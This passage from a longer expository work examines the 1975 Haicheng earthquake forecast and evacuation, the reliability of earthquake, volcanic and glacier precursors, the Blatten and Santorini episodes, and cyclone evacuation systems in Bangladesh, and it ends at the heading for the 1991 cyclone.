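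## Local authority to act on an uncertain forecast: Haicheng, 1975

On the evening of 4 February 1975, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck near Haicheng, in Liaoning province, north-east China. Thousands of people were outdoors in freezing weather because officials had told them to expect an earthquake. About a million people lived in the area of strongest shaking, and 2,041 died. Seismologists issued the forecasts, but Communist Party committees in each county, commune and city decided whether to evacuate, whereas at Pinatubo one director controlled the alert level.

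A few months later, the Chinese government announced that it had successfully predicted the earthquake, and the first foreign scientists to visit largely agreed. Researchers who gained access to the archives three decades later found a much more confused sequence of events.

### A national programme and an inconclusive forecast

Earthquakes around Xingtai, south of Beijing, killed more than 8,000 people in 1966. Premier Zhou Enlai visited the area, and Mao Zedong declared that China must learn to predict earthquakes. Much of the population lived in simple houses that could never be made to withstand an earthquake, so getting people out in time seemed more practical than rebuilding, according to *The Haicheng, China, Earthquake of 4 February, 1975*. Adams, the New Zealand seismologist who wrote the report, toured the damaged area in September 1975.

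A Canadian delegation followed in October. Whitham, Berry and colleagues (1976) write in *Earthquake Prediction in China* that their hosts told them 10,000 technical staff and 100,000 amateurs worked on prediction nationwide. Liaoning had about 250 full-time staff and 10,000 part-time observers, roughly 1,000 of them in Yingkou and Haicheng counties. The amateurs measured natural electric currents in the ground with simple ammeters, checked wells for changes in water level or cloudiness, and reported strange animal behavior.

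Chinese scientists admitted that many of these supposed precursors had no known physical basis. The Canadians accepted some of the changes in ground tilt and in the number of small earthquakes as real precursors. They found no systematic link between ground currents and nearby earthquakes, and they disagreed among themselves about the animals. They were more confident that the amateurs had taught their neighbours what to do in an earthquake.

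In June 1974 China's State Seismological Bureau held a conference on earthquake risk in the north of the country. Most participants expected earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 6 by the end of 1975 in six areas, including the northern Bohai Sea, on Liaoning's coast. They expected a slightly smaller one in a seventh area. The evidence for the northern Bohai included a magnetic anomaly, more small earthquakes, and a rise of 10 to 20 cm in sea level at six tide stations. Some participants expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more, partly because of a drought and a warm winter. Others argued that nothing above magnitude 5.5 would happen for several years because the Earth had begun to rotate faster.

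The State Council (1974), China's cabinet, passed the conference's report to provincial leaders as Document No. 69. The Council told them that the forecast earthquakes "may or may not occur" but that they should prepare as if a large one would. The report recommended appointing at least one official in each of the seven areas to take charge, setting up earthquake offices where there were none, recruiting more amateurs, and making preparations at county level. The prediction was weak, since it covered seven areas and up to 18 months and its supporters disagreed about the reasons for it, but officials could follow the instructions without knowing which scientists were right.

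### The false alarms of the winter

On 20 December 1974, Liaoning's seismologists told local governments to expect an earthquake of about magnitude 4 to 5 within days. A magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near Liaoyang two days later. The anomalies were still increasing, so the seismologists decided that this earthquake was too small to be the one they were waiting for.

They then forecast another earthquake of about magnitude 5 by 5 January, but it did not occur. Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction* reports that 600 oil field workers stayed away from work because of this false alarm. Around the same time, people in the Yingkou area left their houses for two days in midwinter, but no earthquake came.

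The forecasts also kept changing. Whitham and colleagues heard that a provincial meeting on 3 January had identified an area around Yingkou and Haicheng with a radius of about 50 km. But a forecast on 10 January, for a magnitude 6 earthquake within one or two months, again named two possible areas, the second at the eastern end of the peninsula. On 28 January officials in places more than 200 km apart were told that a large earthquake was imminent, but not where. Accounts of the forecast steadily narrowing to Haicheng may partly reflect hindsight.

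The false alarms do not seem to have stopped officials from acting in February. Adams thought people tolerated the disruption because they saw the programme as their own and blamed themselves when it failed. In a later, harsher assessment quoted by Science Friday, he called public participation "an elaborate social bluff" that could divert criticism from the experts. People also had little freedom to refuse. On 4 February militiamen patrolled to keep residents out of their houses, and officials forcibly removed most of those who went back in.

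### From the first foreshock to the earthquake

The municipal observatory at Yingkou was about 20 km from the point where the Haicheng earthquake would begin. On 1 February its seismograph recorded a tiny earthquake. An earthquake's fast P waves arrive before its slower S waves, and each second of delay between them corresponds to roughly 8 km of distance. The delay was 2.5 seconds, so the tiny earthquake was about 20 km away. Apparently the station had never recorded one so close.

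The table follows Adams and Whitham and colleagues, who heard the sequence from Liaoning's seismologists later that year.

| Time | Foreshocks | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | One, of magnitude 0.4 | None reported |
| 2 February | Seven | None reported |
| 3 February, evening | A sharp increase from about 6:30 p.m., to about 50 in total | The observatory warns provincial seismologists and party officials of a large earthquake within one or two days |
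| 4 February, 12:35 a.m. | Still increasing | Provincial seismologists tell the provincial party committee that a major earthquake may soon strike the Haicheng–Yingkou area |
| 7:51 a.m. | The largest, of magnitude 4.7 | None reported at provincial level |
| 10 a.m. | Near their most frequent | The provincial committee telephones party committees in the area and orders preventive measures |
| 2 p.m. | Becoming less frequent | Seismologists meet officials at Haicheng; a general warning tells both counties to expect an earthquake within two days |
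| 7:36 p.m. | | The main earthquake strikes |

The delay between P and S waves hardly changed from one foreshock to the next, so the observatory's staff could tell that the foreshocks all came from one small volume of rock. *The Foreshock Sequence of the February 4, 1975, Haicheng Earthquake* later supported this, locating all the foreshocks that preceded the largest one within a volume about 2 km across. It also suggests that the foreshocks were on a different fault from the main earthquake and probably did not trigger it directly. The staff were right to be alarmed, but they could not have calculated from the foreshocks what would follow.

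The provincial committee issued its telephone orders more than nine hours after the seismologists reported to it. The largest foreshock came during those hours, and some local officials responded by ordering people out, according to Science Friday. A county that acted on that morning shock had nearly twelve hours of lead time, compared with five and a half for one that waited for the general warning at 2 p.m.

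Yingkou County was the better prepared of the two. Cao Xianqing, a former army officer who headed its earthquake office, supervised a network of amateur observatories and had persuaded every commune to open its own earthquake office. In late January he became convinced that a large earthquake was coming. He set up communication, rescue and transport teams and stockpiled thousands of items of winter clothing and about 25 tonnes of baked food. He could do all this without knowing the hour of the earthquake, and the supplies would have helped survivors even if nobody had left home in time.

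The emergency measures in Haicheng that the visitors heard about came after the 2 p.m. meeting. Shops closed, hospitals moved patients into temporary shelters, and communes told people to build simple shelters and leave their houses. Adams confirmed that officials had enforced the evacuation in the large towns of both counties but could not establish how far the order reached into outlying villages. The evacuation area stopped just south of Anshan, a steel city of about a million people, which suffered less damage.

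People with no official role in prediction also made decisions. In Shipengyu, a village in Yingkou County, a film projectionist worried about further earthquakes showed films outdoors to draw people from their homes. Elsewhere, the morning's foreshock frightened residents into leaving without any order.

### What the archives changed

Adams called Haicheng the first major earthquake anywhere that scientists had predicted with enough certainty to take action to protect civilians. He described a warning that grew steadily more precise and ended in an evacuation order, though he noted that his hosts admitted some luck. The Canadians accepted most of this account and thought the programme had "undoubtedly" saved tens of thousands of lives. The USGS called the prediction "an extraordinary achievement".

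These visitors depended on what their hosts told and showed them. Whitham and colleagues reported a death toll of between 250 and 300. The success story spread abroad. In an article, the Geophysical Institute in Alaska described massive evacuations completed just hours before the earthquake and asked whether Alaska could repeat the success.

In 2006 Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and three colleagues published *Predicting the 1975 Haicheng Earthquake*, based on declassified documents and interviews with people involved. According to a summary in That's Mags' *This Day in History*, they found that individual scientists had made short-term predictions but the authorities had made no official one. Evacuation was uncoordinated and varied greatly from place to place. The study put the death toll at 2,041 and called the prediction "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive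 judgement, and good luck".

Wang and his colleagues considered the prediction legitimate, according to a news report quoted in *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006). Officials had forecasts covering the coming months, and some acted on a perceived danger on the day of the earthquake. But the archives undermined the idea that a single official prediction set off a single evacuation.

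The other accounts disagree on when the evacuation order went out. *Historic Earthquakes*, a USGS page, puts it on the day before the earthquake, Beijing Review (2013) on the morning of 4 February, and Adams at 2 p.m. The accounts may differ because different places ordered people out at different times.

According to Beijing Review, a state magazine, Jiang Chentian of the local observatory made a much more precise prediction, writing at 4 p.m. that an earthquake above magnitude 5 would strike between 7 and 8 p.m. Jiang reportedly based this on electric currents in the ground. But Adams, who spoke at length with the staff of the Yingkou observatory seven months after the earthquake, does not mention the prediction, and the Canadians found no reliable relation between such currents and earthquakes.

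Haicheng was only a partial success even by the State Seismological Bureau's own definition, which required a prediction to be correct to within one unit for magnitude, 50 km for location and two or three days for time. The bureau's January forecast gave a magnitude of 5.5 to 6, at least 1.3 units below the actual 7.3. An earthquake of magnitude 7.3 releases about 90 times as much energy as one of magnitude 6. Officials told the Canadians that they had got the place and time right but the magnitude wrong.

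*Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (2020) pools the anomalies reported before the Haicheng earthquake and the 1976 Tangshan earthquake, including changes in ground tilt, magnetism, electric currents, radon and well levels, and counts them over time. Reports became more frequent as each earthquake approached, though the paper's mathematical model of this acceleration fits Haicheng poorly. The paper does not compare these counts with periods that had no large earthquake, so it cannot show how often a similar rise would have been a false alarm. It also leaves out foreshocks, which were the main basis for the warning on 4 February.

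Reports of anomalies may also have increased because more people were looking for them. Liaoning expanded its amateur network from June 1974 and told people to watch for anomalies, and the Canadians wondered whether anxious villagers had simply begun to notice more. Some of the anomalies later turned out to be caused by irrigation. In 1982, Chinese seismologists who had searched the Haicheng earthquake records for reliable precursors wrote in *Seismological Studies of the 1975 Haicheng Earthquake* that they had found some possible indications but were still very far from their goal.

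### How many lives the evacuation saved

*Historic Earthquakes* gives an estimate that more than 150,000 people would have been killed or injured without the prediction and evacuation. Some later accounts present casualty estimates like this as tens of thousands of lives saved, but most earthquake casualties are injuries.

The deaths themselves allow a rough check. IKCEST's *The situation of earthquake in Liaoning Province in 1975* (2018) attributes 1,328 deaths directly to the earthquake, 372 to the cold and 341 to fire, which add up to the 2,041 in the archival study. Suppose that all 1,328 direct deaths (D) were among people who had stayed indoors. In the terms used earlier, D = N × p × (1 − e), and the warning saved N × p × (e − b) lives. Dividing one by the other removes the population and the death rate, which nobody knows precisely:

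Lives saved = D × (e − b) ÷ (1 − e)

If a fifth of the population would have been outdoors without any warning and half actually were, the warning saved about 800 lives. If 80% were outdoors, it saved about 4,000, and if 90% were, about 9,300. For the warning to have saved 20,000, about 95% would have had to be outdoors, which is hard to believe given how uneven the evacuation was. The calculation assumes that those who left and those who stayed had equally dangerous houses. If officials evacuated the worst-hit villages most thoroughly, the true number could be higher.

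There is good evidence that leaving their houses saved people's lives in particular places. Adams visited a settlement where all of the roughly 130 houses had to be rebuilt, but the only casualties were two children slightly injured by falling tiles. The Canadians heard about a production brigade where 80% of the houses were destroyed and nobody died. These places may have been chosen for foreign guests because they were unusually successful, but such results are hard to explain if most people had been inside.

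Some of the other survivors were in timber-framed houses. About half the houses in the area were badly damaged or destroyed, but many timber-framed ones withstood the shaking well enough to protect the people inside. The most dangerous buildings were newer schools, offices and shops made of unreinforced brick and concrete. Most of these were empty when the earthquake struck at 7:36 p.m., and would have been even without a forecast. The hour was less favourable in the villages, where the Canadians thought many people would normally have been in bed.

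The share who would have left anyway (b) is especially uncertain. Months of small earthquakes had made people uneasy, and the magnitude 4.7 foreshock on the last morning drove some of them outside without an order. But they had also been told for months that a large earthquake was likely. Some of them may have left because the programme had taught them what a foreshock could mean, in which case it deserves some credit even where no warning arrived.

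Adams and his hosts agreed that if the earthquake had come in the early hours of the next morning, many people would probably have gone home to sleep and more would have died. The warning covered two days, and the temperature could fall to −20°C. More people were injured by the cold (6,578) than directly by the earthquake (4,292). Most of those injured by the cold may have lost their homes in the earthquake rather than left beforehand, but their injuries show how dangerous a long evacuation in February could have been.

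### Tangshan and Qinglong

At 3:42 a.m. on 28 July 1976, an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 destroyed Tangshan, an industrial city east of Beijing. The official death toll was about 242,000. There had been no foreshocks to alarm the residents, and most were asleep.

About 16% of the 1.5 million people in the Tangshan region died, compared with 0.2% of the million around Haicheng. The Haicheng warning achieved far less than that difference suggests, because the Tangshan earthquake was larger, struck in the middle of the night, and occurred on a fault directly beneath the city.

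There had been some warning of an earthquake near Tangshan. Document No. 69 had named the Beijing–Tianjin area and placed Tangshan in one of its two regional monitoring groups, but its forecast period ended in December 1975. *1976 Tangshan earthquake* describes a possible disagreement in the State Seismological Bureau over whether the next large earthquake would strike eastern or western China. In May 1976 the bureau's experts concluded that no large earthquake would strike the Beijing–Tangshan area. But Wang Chengmin, an analyst at the bureau, is said to have warned at a conference in Tangshan in mid-July of an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more nearby between 22 July and 5 August.

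If that account is accurate, Wang's warning was at least as precise as the official forecasts for Haicheng at the end of January. It did not lead to a general evacuation, and there were no foreshocks to persuade doubters. Peng, in *The success of the prediction of Haicheng earthquake*, writes that prediction at Tangshan failed at this last, imminent stage. But one correct warning among many conflicting ones is much easier to recognize afterwards than it was for the people who had to choose between them.

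Qinglong, a county of about 470,000 people north-east of Tangshan, is supposed to have acted on the warning. Wang Chunqing, who ran the county's earthquake work, attended the conference and took the warning home. The county's leaders then prepared the population. In the best-known version of the story, residents left their homes before the earthquake and nobody died. Admirers contrast this with the quarter of a million deaths elsewhere.

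The details and the size of the achievement are open to dispute. Nspirement, a popular retelling that gives the preparations full credit, reports one death rather than none. It also says that the earthquake damaged more than 180,000 houses in the county and that about 7,300 of them collapsed. That is about 4% of the damaged houses, whereas the earthquake levelled most of Tangshan. If two or three people had been asleep in each collapsed house and a tenth of them had died, the toll would have been about 1,500 to 2,200. The preparations may well have saved many lives, but even without them Qinglong could not have lost people at anything like Tangshan's rate.

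Officials in Qinglong needed permission to act on a doubtful forecast, not a better forecast than their neighbours had. Document No. 69 had already given them that permission by instructing local governments to prepare on the assumption that a large earthquake would come. Local discretion allowed Qinglong to prepare while the national agency was undecided. Other counties had received the same instruction but were also free to do nothing.

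### Correct predictions and justified precautions

A precaution is justified if it was reasonable given what people knew at the time and the burden it would impose, whether or not the event then happens as predicted. By this standard, the 600 oil workers who stayed at home in January may have made a sensible choice, and a county that evacuated because of a worthless sign may have been foolish even if an earthquake followed.

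A forecast needs to be accurate only where an error would change what people do. Expecting magnitude 6 instead of 7.3 made little difference at Haicheng, because either earthquake could bring down houses and the advice would have been to go outside. An error of a few days would have mattered far more, because people could not stay out in the cold indefinitely. The vague forecasts of January were enough to justify storing food and training rescue teams, but evacuating houses in midwinter required a stronger reason. The foreshocks of 3 and 4 February provided one, although many such clusters die away without a large earthquake.

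The success was hard to repeat. EBSCO reports that various Chinese stations later predicted earthquakes that did not happen. Few foreshocks preceded the magnitude 6.0 earthquake that struck Haicheng in May 1978. According to *Tangshan earthquake, 1976*, the government also responded to the 1975 earthquake by ordering inspections of buildings around Beijing and Tianjin to see whether they could withstand an earthquake. Stronger buildings protect people even without a warning, but the work had not gone nearly far enough by July 1976.

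Yingkou and Qinglong alone are not enough to tell whether local discretion led to good decisions overall. The Canadians asked for national figures on false alarms but could not get them. Local committees made the decisions, nobody reported unnecessary evacuations publicly, and central records may not have existed. Cao may have had unusually good judgement, but with so many local officials free to raise the alarm, some were likely to be right by chance. Counties where people spent nights in the cold and no earthquake came are missing from the account.

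## When precursors can be relied on, and when they cannot

Peng and Lei report in *Physical mechanisms of earthquake nucleation and foreshocks* that swarms of small earthquakes much like the one before the Haicheng earthquake have occurred many times in mainland China with no larger earthquake afterwards. To judge how reliably such a swarm signals a large earthquake, seismologists have to count the swarms that weren't followed by one, as well as the large earthquakes that had no swarm beforehand.

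A reliable precursor usually occurs before the event (high sensitivity) and seldom occurs otherwise (high specificity). It also has to leave enough time for protective action, and someone has to be able to observe it before the event. Nobody observed the deep earthquakes beneath Pinatubo, for example, before the eruption.

### Why some hazards give warning

A slope or a glacier often fails gradually. As cracks form, the intact material carries more of the load, so it cracks faster and the whole mass speeds up. Rising magma also has to break rock, which causes earthquakes, and it can lift the ground and release gas.

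Seismologists disagree about whether large earthquakes build up gradually. Prabowo, Lippiello and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?*, describe two simplified hypotheses. In the first, a slow process, such as creeping slip on the fault, prepares the large earthquake and causes foreshocks along the way. In the second, a foreshock is an ordinary small earthquake that happens to trigger a bigger one. If the second is right, large and small earthquakes start in the same way, and a foreshock is of little use in predicting what will follow.

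The standard statistical model of earthquake clusters follows the second hypothesis. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) explains that the model treats each earthquake's magnitude as independent of all earlier ones. In this model, a swarm makes a large earthquake more likely only because it makes earthquakes of every size more likely.

In laboratory experiments, slow slip comes before sudden slip, and tiny tremors often accelerate as the sudden slip approaches. Peng and Lei report that few natural foreshock sequences show this acceleration. Seismologists expected an earthquake of about magnitude 6 at Parkfield, California, between 1988 and 1993. It came in 2004 and was arguably the best-recorded earthquake in the world at the time, but nobody detected any foreshocks near its starting point in the last few days before it. Later analysis found that faint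 tremor deep beneath the fault had increased in the months before the earthquake.

### How often volcanic unrest ends in eruption

*Global link between deformation and volcanic eruption quantified by satellite imagery* (Biggs, Ebmeier and colleagues, 2014) used 18 years of satellite radar to check whether the ground at 198 volcanoes had risen, sunk or otherwise deformed.

| | Erupted | Did not erupt |
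|---|---|---|
| Ground deformed | 25 | 29 |
| No deformation reported | 9 | 135 |

Of the 34 volcanoes that erupted, 25 deformed (a sensitivity of 74%), and of the 164 that did not erupt, 135 did not deform (a specificity of 82%). But only 46% of the volcanoes that deformed also erupted, because most volcanoes did not erupt, and the 18% of those that deformed gave 29 false positives. The 46% includes deformation during or after an eruption. When Biggs and colleagues counted only deformation before an eruption, the figure fell to 31%.

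Other signs of unrest are followed by eruptions about as often. *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013) reviewed reports of earthquakes, gas, heat and ground movement at 228 volcanoes between January 2000 and July 2011, and classified 47% of the unrest as leading to an eruption. The true share may be lower, since observers are less likely to report unrest that fades away. For example, the study's catalogue left out an earlier episode at Santorini.

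Whether unrest counts as a false alarm also depends on how long one waits. Rabaul, in Papua New Guinea, showed unrest from 1983 to 1985 but did not erupt until about ten years later. *Large-scale demonstration of machine learning for the detection of volcanic deformation* lists Iceland's Reykjanes Peninsula among its cases of unrest without eruption, but the peninsula erupted in 2021, after the study's observations ended.

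The lead time varied with the type of volcano. Unrest before eruptions lasted a median of 35 days at steep, cone-shaped stratovolcanoes and 137 days at the broader shield volcanoes. At the three complex volcanoes, which have several vents or overlapping cones, the median was only two days. Most volcanoes in the satellite study had radar images only a few times a year, far too seldom to catch a two-day warning. Phillipson and colleagues also found no evidence that volcanoes with long quiet periods give longer warnings. A volcano that has been quiet for centuries may therefore leave only weeks to install instruments and persuade people of the danger.

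### How many earthquakes have foreshocks

Estimates of how many large earthquakes have foreshocks depend heavily on how seismologists count. Eos reported in 2023 that three methods of grouping earthquakes, applied to the same worldwide records, found foreshocks before 15% to 43% of earthquakes above magnitude 7. *Analysis of Foreshock Sequences in California and Implications for Earthquake Triggering* (Chen and Shearer, 2015) found at least one foreshock within 30 days and 5 km of 53% of isolated California earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more.

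Detecting smaller earthquakes raises the share further. *Pervasive Foreshock Activity Across Southern California* (Trugman and Ross, 2019) used records that included events below magnitude 1 and found foreshocks before nearly 72% of the mainshocks studied, as PreventionWeb reported. But it compared the activity with a constant background rate, although earthquakes naturally cluster. *Rare occurrences of non-cascading foreshock activity in Southern California* (Moutote, Marsan and colleagues, 2021) allowed for this clustering and found unusually high activity before 10 of 53 mainshocks. The activity was exclusively related to the mainshock in only 3 of those cases.

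The dispute continues. *Increased earthquake rate prior to mainshocks* (2023) reports that earthquakes are significantly more frequent before mainshocks, even after aftershocks are removed from the records. Prabowo and colleagues ran a standard method of sorting earthquakes backward in time and found more foreshocks in southern California, particularly among small earthquakes.

All these studies start with a large earthquake and look at what came before it. Someone who has just felt a small earthquake needs to know how likely a larger one is to follow, and larger ones seldom do. *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California* (1985) gives a 6% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more will be followed by a larger one within 5 days and 10 km. The USGS estimate is about 5% within a week. Even the larger earthquake may be harmless. After an earthquake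 of magnitude 3, the southern California study gives less than a 1% chance of one of magnitude 5 or more. The larger earthquake is also most likely to come within the first hour, which leaves little time to warn anyone.

### Why a common precursor can still mean a low probability

In an invented example, a region has a large earthquake in one week out of every 10,000, or about once in 190 years. Half of these earthquakes follow a noticeable swarm. Similar swarms also occur in 1% of all other weeks, or about once every two years. These figures are enough to calculate how likely a large earthquake is once a swarm has begun.

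In a million weeks there would be 100 large earthquakes, 50 of them after a swarm. There would also be 9,999 swarms with no large earthquake. The probability that a swarm is followed by a large earthquake is therefore 50 ÷ 10,049, or about 0.5%. That is about 50 times the probability in an average week, but about 199 out of 200 swarms are still false alarms.

Even if a swarm preceded every large earthquake, the probability of a large earthquake after a swarm would rise only to 1%. It would rise to almost 5% if false swarms, those with no large earthquake afterward, were ten times rarer instead. Finding more foreshocks therefore does little for forecasting unless seismologists can also tell them apart from ordinary earthquakes.

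The same calculation, known as Bayes' rule, is shorter in terms of odds:

Odds after the precursor = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The swarm multiplies the odds of a large earthquake by 50 (0.5 ÷ 0.01), while ground deformation at a volcano multiplies the odds of an eruption by only about 4 (0.74 ÷ 0.18). Deformation is much weaker evidence, but a deforming volcano is still far more likely to erupt than the swarm is to end in a large earthquake, because eruptions were more common to begin with. During the study, 34 of the 198 volcanoes erupted, partly because it covered 18 years. In a three-year sample of 504 volcanoes, 28% of those that deformed also erupted, and the chance in any one week would be much smaller.

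Official forecasts during real swarms can give similarly low probabilities. When a swarm began near the Salton Sea in southern California, seismologists estimated a 19% chance that it would lead to a larger earthquake of a size the area had seen in the past century, and about a 1% chance of one above magnitude 7, according to Discover's *Trying to Forecast Earthquakes Near the Salton Sea*.

### The inverse-rate method

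Some precursors can also help to estimate when a failure will happen. Voight (1988), in *A method for prediction of volcanic eruptions*, applied to volcanoes a rule that also describes landslides and other failing materials. If v is the rate of a precursor, such as the speed of a slope or the number of earthquakes per day, then

dv/dt = A × v^α

where A and α are constants fitted to the measurements. The faster the slope moves, the faster it accelerates. When α is 2, which is common, the inverse of the rate falls in a straight line:

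1/v = A × (t_f − t)

Here t is the current time and t_f is the time of failure. At t_f the inverse of the speed reaches zero. This would mean infinite speed, which is impossible, so the slope must give way by about then.

Suppose surveyors measure a glacier every four days:

| Day | Speed (cm per day) | Inverse (days per cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 0.06 |
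| 12 | 25 | 0.04 |

The inverse falls by 0.02 every four days, so it will reach zero on day 20. This date is hard to guess from the speeds, which curve upwards, but easy to find by extending the straight line of the inverses with a ruler.

The estimate is sensitive to errors. If the surveyors had measured 20 cm per day on day 12 instead of 25, a line from the first measurement to the last would have reached zero on day 24. The trend may also be curved. If α is 3, a straight line through the latest measurements gives twice the time actually left, which could be fatal. If α is 1.5, it gives half.

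The method fails if the acceleration stops, which can happen when magma stalls or a slope settles. It also cannot anticipate a sudden outside trigger, such as heavy rain. Because it needs a precursor that keeps increasing, it could not have used Pinatubo's gas emission or earthquake counts from the first days of June 1991 to date the eruption. Gas emission was falling and earthquake counts were flat.

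Even if the method works, the acceleration may start too late to be useful. *Climate warming and stability of cold hanging glaciers* (2011) examines the 1895 icefall at Altels, the largest known in the Alps. It suggests that meltwater had weakened the glacier's attachment to the bedrock, and that a glacier failing this way may show no visible sign until a few days before it falls.

Evidence for the method often comes from events that have already happened. Voight and Cornelius (1991), in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, showed how it might have predicted two episodes of dome growth at Mount St Helens and two explosive eruptions at Redoubt, in Alaska. But choosing the right measurements is easier when the date of the eruption is known. Grasso and Zaliapin (2004), in *Predictability of volcano eruption*, complained that most studies of eruption prediction did not measure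 reliability and often reported only a single success. A more recent version of the method, in *Volcanic eruption time forecasting using a stochastic enhancement*, adds random noise to the equation to give a range of probable dates instead of a single date.

### Blatten and the Weisshorn

Blatten, a Swiss village of about 300 people, lay below the Birch Glacier. In May 2025 rock from an unstable peak fell onto the glacier, and its weight helped push the ice downhill faster. By 19 May the authorities had ordered everyone out. On 28 May the glacier collapsed. Rock and ice buried most of the village, and one man died.

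The danger at Blatten was unusually easy to observe. Instruments could measure the movement of the rock and ice directly, whereas scientists at Pinatubo had to infer the movement of magma from gas and earthquakes. The authorities at Blatten moved people out nine days before the collapse, when they could not yet calculate its date and it was still unclear whether the mountainside would come down at once or in pieces.

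Hardly anyone in the buried houses could have survived, so the evacuation probably saved most of the people who would otherwise have been at home that afternoon. It could not save the buildings, and experts believe large amounts of heating oil and fuel are still under the debris (Locher and Achtermann, 2026, *Fuel threat lingers beneath buried Swiss mountain village*).

Faster movement does not always mean a glacier is about to collapse. Randa, a village of about 400 people elsewhere in the same canton, lies some 2,500 m below a hanging glacier on the Weisshorn. Ice broke off there five times between 1973 and 2005, according to *Icequakes coupled with surface displacements for predicting glacier break-off* (2010). On 24 August 2026 the ice was moving so much faster than usual that the monitoring went up to level 3, as Heimann reported in *Oberwalliser Gemeinde Randa warnt vor Gletscherabbruch*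 (2026). Two days later, officials and experts said residents were in no immediate danger, according to Swissinfo's *Experts downplay risk from unstable Swiss glacier* (2026).

*Erster Neuschnee erhöht Gefahr eines Gletscherabbruchs in Randa (VS)* (Pejakovic, 2026) reports that the glacier was still unstable in late October and that fresh snow had increased the risk of a fall. If Randa had evacuated at the first sign of acceleration, its residents would have been away for two months by then.

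Danger can remain after a partial collapse. On 24 March 2005, about 100,000 cubic metres of ice fell from an unstable mass of roughly 500,000 cubic metres on the Weisshorn glacier. Most of the glacier came down a week later, according to *Icequakes as precursors of ice avalanches* (2009).

### Santorini

In late January 2025, a swarm of thousands of earthquakes began beneath the sea north-east of Santorini, a Greek volcanic island. The largest, on 10 February, had a magnitude of 5.3. Schools closed, and more than 11,000 people left the island, most by choice. The swarm then died down without an eruption or a larger earthquake.

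At first, scientists could not tell whether the earthquake swarm pointed to an eruption or a larger earthquake. Santorini is an active volcano, and nearby faults had produced an earthquake of more than magnitude 7 in 1956. People can reduce their risk from an earthquake by avoiding weak buildings and steep cliffs, but a large eruption might require them to leave the island.

Later research attributed the swarm to magma that had pushed through the crust and stopped a few kilometres below the seabed. The people who feared an eruption were right that something unusual was happening underground, but they could not have known in early February that the magma would stop. Worldwide, slightly more than half of reported volcanic unrest ends without an eruption.

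## Precedent built into institutions: cyclone evacuation in Bangladesh and Odisha

Forecasters can track a tropical cyclone for days before it reaches land, so they face much less doubt than scientists monitoring a restless volcano or a swarm of small earthquakes. They still have to judge where the storm will land and how high it will raise the sea. Most victims drown in the storm surge, the rise in sea level caused by the storm's wind and low pressure. The Bay of Bengal is shallow and narrows towards the north, which makes surges higher, and the low-lying delta of Bangladesh is at its northern end. According to *Assessing Risks from Cyclones for Human Lives and Livelihoods*, 70 cyclones have killed about 1.5 million people in Bangladesh since 1797.

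Bangladesh and the Indian state of Odisha, further down the same coast, each suffered a catastrophic cyclone and then set up an organisation to evacuate people before the next one. Later storms killed far fewer people in both places.

### The Bhola cyclone and its aftermath

The Bhola cyclone struck East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) on 12 November 1970. It was only moderately strong, but it arrived at high tide with a surge of 20 feet (6 m). *The deadliest tropical cyclone in history?* (Frank and Husain, 1971) put the death toll at about 300,000, based on 200,000 confirmed burials and another 50,000 to 100,000 people missing. An accurate count was difficult because many workers had recently come to the islands. Other estimates go up to 500,000.

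According to The New Humanitarian's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths*, the country had two coastal radars that could detect storms only within 200 miles, and a satellite picture of the cyclone took up to 23 hours to arrive from the United States. *Atmospheric Hazards Preparedness in Bangladesh* (Haque, 1997) reports that no warnings reached rural coastal communities. Fewer than 1% of people evacuated.

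Before Bhola, cyclones in 1960 and 1961 had shown the danger of storm surges and killed around 20,000 people. The government responded by building 132 two-storey council offices whose upper floors could serve as refuges, but in 1970 only 44 working cyclone shelters existed for a population of about 65 million.

The 1970 disaster also had far greater political consequences. It came three weeks before Pakistan's first democratic elections, and many people saw the military government's relief effort as inadequate. The Awami League campaigned on the rulers' callousness and won a landslide in East Pakistan. When the rulers refused to give up power, the crisis led to war and, in 1971, to an independent Bangladesh. Hossain (2017), in *The 1970 Bhola Cyclone, Nationalist Politics and the Subsistence Crisis Contract*, argues that the cyclone put disaster management on the nationalist agenda. In Hossain's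 account, the famine of 1974 then confirmed an unwritten contract that the state must protect people from disasters and hunger. If that is right, the death toll mattered partly because a government had lost its legitimacy over it.

The new state and the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme in 1972. The storm also prompted a United Nations resolution, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) began a tropical cyclone project in response in 1971, according to WMO's *World's deadliest tropical cyclone was 50 years ago*.

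### From forecast to household

The Storm Warning Centre in Dhaka tracks cyclones with satellites, radar and weather stations. When a storm threatens the coast, the centre alerts ports, broadcasters, the Cyclone Preparedness Programme and a national committee chaired by the prime minister. The programme radios the warning to its offices in the coastal subdistricts, which alert volunteer units in the villages.

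Each unit covers one or two villages. In 2007 it had ten men and five women. The villagers chose them, and many were teachers or community leaders. They carried megaphones, hand sirens and transistor radios. Unit members spread the warning, carry out rescues, give first aid and help people reach shelters.

Volunteers receive the forecast as a signal number from 1 to 11. Signals 1 to 4 call for precaution, 5 to 7 mean danger, and 8 to 11 mean great danger. Volunteers hoist one, two or three flags to match. Each level has its own instructions, from getting a radio and torch ready to leaving for a shelter.

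The signal numbers were devised for ports and ships, and villagers often misread them. Chowdhury, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Cyclone Aftermath*, a review of studies done after the 1991 cyclone, explain that signals 8, 9 and 10 all indicated the same danger and differed only in the storm's path relative to the port of Chittagong. Many people thought 10 was worse than 8, so a family might stay at home at signal 8, waiting for a higher number that would come only if the storm was on a different path. The simpler alert levels at Pinatubo also confused people, but officials there knew which level meant it was time to leave.

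### The 1991 cyclone

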